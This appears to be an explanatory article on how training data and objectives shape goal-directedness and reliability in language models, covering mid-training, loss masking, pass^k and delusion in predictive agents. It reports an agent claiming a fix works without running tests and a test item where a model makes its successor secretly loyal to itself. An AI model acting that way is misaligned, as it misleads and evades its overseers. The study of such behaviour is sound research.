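# What training data and objectives make language models goal-directed and reliable

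## What do "goal-directed" and "reliable" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train such models in stages. The first and largest stage teaches the model to predict ordinary text, such as web pages, books, papers and code. Later stages train it to work as an agent, which is a model running in a loop where it acts, sees the result and acts again until the task ends. People who give an agent a task want it to be goal-directed, meaning that it applies the abilities it has to that task. They also want it to be reliable, meaning roughly that it succeeds consistently and does little damage when it fails. Predicting text doesn't explicitly require either property, so it matters what each stage of training teaches.

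### The training stages

Pretraining comes first. Take a text of N tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and let θ stand for the model's weights. The next-token loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ)

At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The training signal is very dense because every token is a target. But the loss measures only resemblance to the training text, so a forum post with a wrong answer is as good a target as one with the right answer.

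This stage is much larger than the rest of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion in mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion from long documents, depending on the size of the model. For the larger model, these steps took about the first 47 days of a 56-day run.

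Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. The term had no standard meaning, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition. It describes a phase between pretraining and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow) that mixes specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instructions, with general text, and uses less data than pretraining but more than post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why coding agents need this phase. Pretraining corpora contain almost no agent interactions, and pretraining usually shows the model 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, too few to hold a whole software repository. Their mid-training for NVIDIA's Nemotron models uses 256,000 tokens at a time. About 41% of the data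 is code changes that programmers submitted to public projects, often with the problem reports behind them; 20% is whole repositories, 20% is replayed pretraining text and 10% is records of agents at work. The rest is edit histories, build logs and long documents.

A "base model", meaning a model before instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, may already have been through mid-training, in which case it no longer models only ordinary text. For example, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data for their base model.

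Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate selected examples of good responses or agent work, using the next-token loss again. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempt τ at a task, a scorer gives the attempt a reward R(τ), and training pushes up the expected reward E[R(τ)]. The scorer may be a second model that has learned human preferences, or a program such as a test suite. An outcome reward scores only the checked result, so an attempt of many thousands of tokens gets a single number. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) used a common version, GRPO, in *Don't Mask the Environment*. In their setup, the model makes 16 attempts at each task, a checker marks each one pass or fail, and the update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable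 and those of below-average attempts less so. This gives far less signal per token than imitation does, but the signal comes from on-policy data, meaning situations the model itself brought about, and depends on whether the attempt succeeded. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and rewards from a checking program teach judgment.

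Real pipelines are more complicated than this order suggests. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that started from an older one and learned to match a larger model's predictions over a trillion tokens. Next came extra training on Indian languages, long-context training, 65.4 billion tokens of agentic mid-training, SFT, and reinforcement learning with both kinds of score. A last stage merged the skills of several specialist teacher models. When a finished agent does well, it is rarely obvious which stage was responsible.

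### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The software around the model, its harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The network keeps only its weights between queries, so everything the agent has learned about the task so far is in the prompt.

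A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. Zhang and colleagues write it as τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where x is the task, each a is an action and each o is the observation the environment returns. For example, x could be "The discount test fails; fix the code without changing the test."

| Step | Action (the model writes it) | Observation (the environment returns it) |
|---|---|---|
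| 1 | Run the test | 1 failed: expected 90.0, got 99.9 |
| 2 | Open the file with the pricing function | `return price - rate / 100` |
| 3 | Change the line to `return price - price * rate / 100` | File saved |
| 4 | Run the test again | 1 passed |
| 5 | Tell the user that the discount now takes a percentage of the price | (the loop ends) |

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent says at the end of a task from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Here the outcome is whether the test passes on the code as the agent left it. An outcome reward would give this trajectory a 1, but it would also give a 1 to an agent that skipped step 4 and happened to be right.

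### Loss masking

When developers fine-tune a model on this trajectory they must decide which tokens count. Loss masking gives each token a weight mᵢ of 1 or 0, and the loss becomes

L(θ) = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ) / Σᵢ mᵢ

The usual choice is 1 for everything in the action column and 0 for the task and the observations. At step 3 the model still reads the faulty line and learns to produce the edit given that line, but it isn't trained to predict the line itself or the "1 failed" before it.

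Computing loss on the user's request wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, gives two further reasons for masking observations. The model would otherwise memorise the contents of particular databases, and in reinforcement learning the update would include tokens that the model never chose. Pretraining typically masks nothing, and Singhal and colleagues note that this makes it unclear how to include agent records in it. They found that training on tool responses during mid-training hurt results after SFT, so they masked those responses.

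Zhang and colleagues challenge the convention of masking observations. To predict "1 passed" after step 3, a model has to represent what the edit does, and that could be worth learning even though a deployed agent never writes its own observations. They fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens, once with the observations masked and once without. The masked and unmasked versions performed about equally after SFT but differed after identical reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 7.2% of single attempts without the mask and 5.6% with it. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on single attempts without the mask (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when it needed only one success in 16 tries (27.0% against 23.6%). Both of the 8-billion-parameter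 model's differences are a little under two standard errors, so they are suggestive at best. The result also doesn't flatly contradict NVIDIA's, because NVIDIA removed the mask at a different stage and measured before any reinforcement learning.

### Goal-directedness

An agent that makes the edit in step 3 and reports success without running the test again has left an ability unused: it can run tests, as step 1 shows. An agent that reads everything, runs everything and still cannot see what is wrong with the formula has a different trouble. It lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build their definition on this difference. Goal-directedness is a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they measure it as

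GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

Here R is the model's return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R* is the return the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than random actions.

R* is the hard part to estimate. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a noisy tool that it can use as often as it likes. A separate test first measures how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block. A simulated agent then makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks with the tallest estimates. Its average tower height is R*. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated agent's average 17 cm and the real model's average 16.5 cm. Then GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that is poor at measuring could score 1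 and still build a shorter tower than a skilled but careless model.

This method assumes, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model doesn't use its full ability even on the small task, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. The method also requires tasks that can be divided cleanly into parts, and much real work can't be.

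Their measure concerns the goal in the prompt, not whether a model has goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal-directedness" in the second sense, to mean a drive to pursue goals and a capacity to hold preferences about the world. Under that definition, a model trained to imitate human text has no goal-directedness until later training adds it, typically through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A tower-building score can't test this claim, because a model might apply itself fully to any task it receives without preferring anything, or might neglect its task because of a strong preference.

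*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to infer a model's goals from its behaviour or find them in its internal states, and concludes that neither approach measures goal-directedness objectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) agrees that there is no established method for attributing goals, but combines the two approaches to study an agent crossing a grid. The measurement problem is less serious when the experimenter has written the goal into the prompt and can score the result than when the goal is unknown and has to be inferred. For an agent with a task, the sense of goal-directedness that matters is the pursuit of a goal it has been given.

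### Reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers don't consider an average success rate enough, and divides reliability into four dimensions.

An agent is consistent if it does the same thing each time it runs the same task. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score for outcomes is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Consistency also includes how similar the agent's actions and costs are across runs.

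Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance under small changes, such as a tool timing out, a date appearing in another format, or the user wording the request differently. The score is accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it, so a drop from 80% to 72% gives 0.9.

An agent is predictable when its confidence matches its success rate and is higher on the attempts that succeed than on those that fail. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is well calibrated, but its user can't tell from the confidence which results to check.

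Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to mean bounded harm, which combines how often the agent breaks a constraint with how severe the violations are. They leave it out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still have a good average score.

All four are meant to be independent of raw capability, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes. This helps engineers separate unreliability from low capability, but such an agent isn't reliable in the ordinary sense. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, defining reliability as the probability that all repeated runs of a task succeed. For training, repeated success is the better target, alongside robustness, predictability and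 bounded harm.

### Counting repeated success: pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe k attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. The two are equal at k = 1 and diverge as k grows, sometimes widely. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested one strong computer-use agent that had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%.

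Both measures average the results across tasks, and these averages depend on how much the success rate varies from task to task. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
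| pass^3 | 73% | 76% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 58% |

For A, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For B it is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, which is (1 + 0.168)/2, or about 58%. A benchmark that reports average success would give both agents the same score, and their pass@8 scores are almost the same too. Because pᵏ curves upwards, pass^k is always lowest for a given average when the success rate is the same on every task, as it is for A. Another advantage of B, not shown in the table, is that all its failures fall in one half of the tasks, so a user who learns which half can check only those tasks.

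In practice nobody knows p, and plugging in an observed success rate gives biased answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) solves this for pass@k by running the task n times, calculating the chance that k runs drawn from those n without replacement would all be failures, and subtracting that chance from 1. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the matching estimate for pass^k. If c of the n runs succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For pass^8, nine successes in ten runs give 9/45, or 20%, well below the 43% from calculating 0.9⁸, while ten in ten give 100%. An estimate from a handful of runs on a single task is therefore useful only when averaged with estimates from many other tasks.

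The same arithmetic applies to training signals. Agents A and B both have an average outcome reward of 0.9, so reinforcement learning that maximises this average doesn't favour the one people would rather depend on. Imitation training rewards a model for resembling good work, whether or not its own work would succeed, and pretraining rewards it for resembling whatever people wrote. This leaves open which of these stages makes a model goal-directed and which makes it reliable.

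## Does ordinary text teach a model to pursue goals?

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting what people wrote, but people usually write for a reason. Someone who files a bug report wants the bug fixed, and someone who writes a bad review of a pair of trousers wants to warn other buyers. If a writer's purpose affects which words come next, a model that infers the purpose will predict those words better. Pretraining could therefore teach a model a good deal about goals without rewarding it for reaching one.

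### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, sets out this argument formally. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U. Training text contains only the utterances, so the model learns to approximate

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) p(I | B, D) p(B, D)

where the sum runs over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that writers might have. Nobody tells the model what these are, but the start of a document is evidence about them, and they affect how it continues. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations then influence what the models write.

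His simplest demonstration is an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its articles come from authors who believe a set of propositions A, a third from authors who believe a different set B, and a third from authors who believe both sets, even where the two conflict. Each article has one unnamed author. Suppose that A and B are the same size and don't overlap, and that an article opens with five propositions from A. An A-believer always writes such an opening, while someone who believes both sets does so one time in 32. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author is an A-believer, and the next proposition will come from A with a probability of about 98%. A model that ignored authorship would put this probability at 50%. Its average loss on the choice between A and B would be 0.69, against about 0.08 for a model that inferred the author's beliefs, so ordinary next-token training favours models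 that infer them.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of this kind. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an A-believer, 33% fitted a B-believer and 36% fitted only someone who believed everything. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to its average state for A-believers' articles, it generated A-believer articles 89% of the time.

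The evidence from real text is less clear-cut. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings and found a single neuron that predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Another group edited a model's internal representation of a beaker in a laboratory protocol to mark it as empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour from it.

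These cases concern attitudes and beliefs. For evidence about goals, Andreas relies on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. This shows that a model can adopt the aims of different writers, at least for the length of an answer, but not that it can keep to an aim while the situation changes. Some of the paper's other samples come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so they are weaker evidence about what ordinary text alone teaches.

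Andreas doesn't claim that a language model is an agent. The encyclopedia network has no consistent set of beliefs across articles, though it can imitate someone who has one. He also doubts that a network with a fixed number of layers can do the open-ended search that planning often requires, and he lists long-term memory among the missing parts. He hopes that pretraining supplies a map from goals to behaviour, so that later training only has to connect a given goal to it.

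Some people go further and describe pretraining as behavioural cloning, which means training a model to copy what an agent did in each situation. They treat each typed word as an action, so in their view a pretrained model has already learned from a vast number of agents. But cloning requires the situation as well as the action, and a finished document leaves out much of what its author saw and did while producing it.

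### What a pull request leaves out

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers review and merge if they accept it. Suppose a programmer fixed the discount bug from the earlier example and submitted the fix to a public project in a pull request. If the maintainers merged it, the pull request would become part of the text that models train on.

| Part of the work | What the pull request contains | What it omits |
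|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | The issue, in which a user describes the wrong price | The searches, and the files the programmer opened and ruled out |
| Reading the code | The files as they stood before the change | Which passages the programmer read, and in what order |
| Making the change | The final patch, sometimes as a series of commits | Edits that the programmer tried and threw away |
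| Testing | Any tests that the programmer added or changed | What the tests printed after each attempt |

*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes this as a mismatch between what a model sees in training and what it has to do in use. A project's history shows which files changed, but not how the developer found them or how test results shaped the revisions. Such text also overrepresents success, because failed checks and error messages are usually gone before publication.

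The benchmark SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks made from pull requests in 12 popular Python projects, according to UT Austin's *How Models Are Made*. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and the grader keeps the merged patch and the tests. A pull request therefore contains enough to check an agent's work. But a model that learns to go straight from the issue to the patch gets no practice at the steps in between, which may be most of the job in a large project.

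Other kinds of text preserve more of the process. In a troubleshooting thread, a user posts an error, tries somebody's suggestion and comes back with a new error, much like the alternating actions and observations of a trajectory. Commit histories show code changing over time, and build logs show how a machine responded. Such text is much scarcer than finished products, and it is also incomplete. A commit history usually omits whatever the programmer tried between commits, and a log seldom shows what the programmer did about the error.

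NVIDIA's Nemotron is one of the pretraining corpora that contain almost no agent interactions, so Singhal and colleagues looked for mid-training text that recorded more of the software development process. They built documents that show a file's initial state, the commits that changed it (from one to several dozen), and its final state. They also added build and test logs, because pull requests don't show how the environment responded. The logs came to 6.5 billion tokens, compared with 217 billion for pull requests and their linked issues.

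They then tested how much this natural material helps without any records of agents at work. They mid-trained one copy of a model on 100 billion tokens of it and gave another copy no mid-training, then put both through the same 100 billion tokens of SFT for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the extra text raised the success rate only from 59.7% to 60.5%. On a multilingual version the rate rose from 55.9% to 57.1%, and on Terminal-Bench, a noisier test of command-line work, it fell from 22.9% to 18.5%. Including agent records in the mixture produced most of the improvement that Singhal and colleagues found. The long SFT stage may have taught both copies the same things, so natural text could still teach a model something about working towards a goal. But the results suggest that a developer can't close the gap just by adding more commit histories and logs.

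### The dispute under *A Bear Case*

A good enough predictor might reconstruct the missing process. The discussion under *A Bear Case*, an essay that Thane Ruthenis posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, included a dispute over whether real models do this. The essay predicted that language models would become very useful tools but that the methods of the time would not produce broadly capable autonomous agents. By genuine agency, it meant staying on target over a long chain of steps, even after the task has become far more complicated than any pattern the model memorised. It judged that models had barely improved on this measure since GPT-3.5.

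One commenter's objection resembles an extreme version of Andreas's argument. A person's writing depends on their ability to notice details and pursue distant goals, so a model that predicted the writing well enough would need some equivalent of those abilities. Ruthenis accepted this for a perfect predictor but thought that real training could lower the loss more easily by teaching the model more facts, and that developers would run out of data and computing power before the model had to learn agency. The commenter answered that traces of agency are almost everywhere in text, so a general skill should help prediction more than a collection of facts. Neither of them estimated how much of the loss depends on agency, and without an estimate it's hard to say who is right. In the pull request, for instance, most of the tokens are ordinary code that a model can predict fairly well without knowing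 how the programmer found the bug.

Ruthenis also argued that if text taught agency, some prompt should have brought it out of a base model by then, and probably out of GPT-4. Asking models to think step by step had improved their reasoning almost immediately, but nobody had found a similar prompt that made them act as agents, such as an instruction to be obsessed with the goal.

The reply was that failing to elicit an ability from a model doesn't show that the model lacks it. Prompts had never produced the very long, self-correcting reasoning of the newer models either. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems produced it, and then a project called s1 brought out much of the same ability by fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples. The argument is that so few examples could hardly have taught the skill from nothing, so the model must already have had most of it. Agency might likewise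 be present already and need only the right training signal to bring it out. Ruthenis took this possibility seriously and assigned it part of the remaining 20% of probability.

The reply is logically sound, but s1 supports it less than it appears to. The project used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, so the result can't show what the model learned from ordinary text. The reply also needs a limit on how much fine-tuning counts as elicitation, because otherwise no failure could be evidence against it. A thousand examples seems few enough to count. NVIDIA's 100 billion tokens of SFT seem like too many, although a much smaller amount might have achieved part of the effect.

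The essay predicted that reports of AI models producing innovations autonomously would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. That prediction failed when an OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis accepts the result and now grants that current methods can reach superhuman levels in hacking, "workmanlike" mathematics and research on current kinds of models. The prediction that GPT-5 would be a smaller step than GPT-4.5 is harder to score, because it concerned a model with a hundred times GPT-4's scale and the essay expected OpenAI to give the GPT-5 name to something else. The forecast that these methods would not produce broad autonomous agents extends into the 2030s.

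Ruthenis still maintains that models are bad at conceptually new work and that skills learned from checkable rewards don't carry over to other domains. Staying on track over a long project is a partial exception, since rewards in simulated environments might teach some of that skill. A commenter pointed out that the Navier–Stokes result had already required thousands of parallel agents to stay coordinated.

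This record counts against the essay's pessimism about language models as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because the systems behind these successes were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The claim that text alone doesn't produce an agent needs to be tested on base models.

### Procedure and disposition

Researchers have gathered more controlled evidence by tracing a model's behaviour back to particular documents, or by changing the documents and retraining the model. They ask whether text can teach a model how to do something or which of two things to do, both of which are part of pursuing a goal.

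*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimates how strongly documents from a 2.5-billion-token sample of pretraining data influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents often demonstrated a method in formulae or code, so the models had apparently learned something more general than stored answers.

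This is good evidence that procedures in text can carry over to new problems. But a worked solution in mathematics shows its steps, which the pull request leaves out. Ordinary text also may not be the best source even for abstract procedures. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that a short warm-up on abstract, structured data improves later pretraining on language, code and mathematics, and that the warm-up complements what the model learns from the standard data.

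Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the more ambitious experiment on disposition in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, and varied only the text about AI. One model had the ordinary mixture. Another had the mixture without documents that discussed AI or described malevolent non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two had the ordinary mixture plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved as their developers would want, and in the other's they didn't.

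The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose between making it faithful to the developers' specification and making it secretly loyal to the model's own values. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like the ones in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

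| Text about AI in training | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The aligned stories had a large effect, even on questions they weren't written for. The misaligned stories had little effect. Guessing would give 50%, because each question had two options and was asked in both orders. The ordinary model therefore only slightly preferred the aligned option on the article questions, and the misaligned stories removed that preference. The results fit Andreas's account quite well, since the prompt told the models that they were AI assistants, and they answered as the assistants in their training text would have.

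The difference remained after SFT and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the aligned stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained with the misaligned stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

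The stories didn't have to be included from the start. When the researchers added the aligned ones only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the stories were included throughout. Adding the stories lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers did only one training run per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

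A small amount of text can therefore change which option a model prefers. Tice and colleagues couldn't test whether the model would act on that preference over many steps, because their models were too weak to use tools or work through a long task.

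## Why can a model predict experts well and still act badly?

A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess by making whatever move it predicts. A language model works as an agent in much the same way. But when a model acts, the record it predicts from fills up with its own choices instead of somebody else's. As a result, even a perfect predictor can be a poor agent, and a slightly imperfect one can do much worse than its error rate suggests. The evidence comes mostly from proofs and toy problems, and some of it applies to language models better than the rest.

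### Auto-suggestive delusion

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes an expert trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from private data. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. A model is trained on records that show the trades and the results but not what the trader knew. Half the records read "buy, profit" and half read "sell, profit". After learning them perfectly, the model predicts purchases and sales with equal probability, and it predicts a profit after either.

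If the model then trades by itself, it chooses at random and loses money half the time. Yet after each trade it still predicts a profit with certainty. In the training data, a purchase was proof that the stock was about to rise, because the trader knew it would. The model's own purchase is not evidence of a rise, but the model makes the same prediction because both purchases look the same in the record.

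Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this an auto-suggestive delusion, and they trace it to a confusion between two kinds of inference. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. If an expert who knew θ chose the action, then Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the evidence in the choice itself. If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the choice contains no such evidence and the factor has to go:

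P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Here do(a) means the action came from outside the process that produced the training data. A model that has only learned to predict the next token treats its own actions the same way as the expert's, so it in effect uses the first formula for both.

The extra factor can outweigh real evidence. One demonstration by Ortega and colleagues uses five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then plays 20 rounds without being told which machine is best. Suppose it starts with machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best by a factor of three, because the best machine loses 25% of the time and the others 75%. But the model also treats its own choice as evidence for machine 3,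 which raises the odds by a factor of six (60% versus 10%). Its belief that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% after the loss, when it should have fallen to about 8%.

In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the model settled on a wrong machine. In one of these, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When they removed the extra factor, the model tried several machines in all three new runs and ended up mostly on the best one. Six runs are too few to measure how often the model settles on a wrong machine, but the arithmetic explains why it does.

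Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model must then continue a text that names Maxwell as the author. In the training data, people who named an author often had the paper in front of them, so the model may continue as if Maxwell wrote it and add details to match. A coding agent could make a similar mistake. In a merged pull request, "this fixes the rounding error" usually comes from a programmer who ran the tests, although the text seldom includes the output. An agent that writes the same sentence without running the tests has produced what looks like good evidence that the fix works, and it may move on without checking.

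The delusion matters much less if the observations reveal the hidden fact. An agent that runs the test and reads "1 failed" has strong evidence against its guess. The risk is greatest when the agent doesn't check, or when the environment gives no clear feedback.

Douglas and colleagues built a padlock with 15 switches to test a remedy. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five change from game to game. The experts in the training records know the whole code, so the lock always opens once they have flipped the last switches. A small transformer learned the ten fixed settings from these records but could not learn the other five from them, and it was far too confident that its own attempts had opened the lock. The researchers then retrained it on those attempts, with labels showing whether the lock had opened. Their measure of delusion,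 which compares the predicted chance of success with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

Retraining raised the model's success rate only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%. It mostly corrected the model's predictions about the results of its actions, not the actions themselves. A model trained only on random play opened the lock just 0.05% of the time, so most of the skill still came from the expert records.

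Retraining corrects the delusion because the model has never seen the code, so its choices can't depend on it. The new records therefore show what happens when somebody flips the switches without knowing the code. But the results have to come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues point out that if a model's text goes back into a training corpus without such results, the model learns to confirm its own delusions. Their remedy requires an expert who supplies the right action in each situation the model reaches, much as in DAgger, a method for learning from corrections.

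### Predictor-policy incoherence

Records also don't show how competent the person acting is. Andreas argued that a model can often infer what kind of author it is reading, and Douglas and colleagues found that this skill creates a second problem, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. Some opening moves help only if the later moves are good too. If most players in the data would follow such a move with bad ones, the model learns that the move usually leads to defeat. It then avoids the move, even if it would have played the later moves perfectly.

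One example is a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they play next. A player who opens with a diamond and later plays a heart loses.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Those who open with a diamond have a one-in-four chance of playing two more, so they win a quarter of their games. Those who open with a heart win half. A model can learn to predict these players perfectly, and the usual way to make it try to win is to ask for the moves of a player whose game ended in a win. Bayes' rule gives

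P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The model therefore opens with a diamond, the best move, less often than the random players did. When it does open with a diamond, it plays the rest perfectly, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with two more. It chooses its opening as if it were going to play badly later, even though it plays well.

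In general, let π be a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and let R = 1 stand for a win. Asking for a win turns π into a new policy:

G(π)(a | s) = p(a | s, R = 1), for a player who follows π

Training the model on its own games and then asking it for a win again applies G a second time. This time a diamond opening always wins, so its probability becomes (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 1/2. Douglas and colleagues report only the first result, 1/3, but later rounds can be calculated the same way.

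| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Wins after a diamond | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to win | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating G leads to an optimal policy in the limit. They assume a finite number of states, actions and steps, a fixed starting state, and a pass-or-fail reward that depends only on the final state and action. The first policy must also give every action some probability in every state. If nobody in the data ever opened with a diamond, retraining would never introduce the move. A language model technically meets this condition because it gives every token at least a tiny probability, but a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance won't appear in any practical number of attempts.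 The proof also assumes that in each round the model has unlimited games to learn from and fits them perfectly.

Convergence can also be slow. For a single decision between two actions with success rates p₁ and p₂, k rounds multiply the odds of choosing the first over the second by (p₁/p₂)ᵏ. If the rates are 90% and 45%, four rounds turn even odds into 16 to 1, but if they are 90% and 89%, reaching 10 to 1 takes about 206 rounds. This kind of retraining therefore removes bad habits much faster than it adds the last few points of reliability.

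Douglas and colleagues also trained a Decision Transformer to play noughts and crosses. A Decision Transformer learns from games labelled with their results, then plays for whichever result the user specifies. Theirs had 2.7 million parameters and learned from all 255,168 possible games. With the label for a win, it scored 0.71 against a random opponent when it moved first, counting a draw as half a point. Retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised the score to 0.82, and a second round to 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the retraining games.

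However, the measured incoherence didn't fall steadily. It was measured by how much the model's choices changed when the label for a win was added, and for the player moving first it went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit, so this doesn't contradict it. But the experiment doesn't establish that falling incoherence raised the scores, since practice against the same kind of opponent might have raised them anyway.

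### Compounding errors

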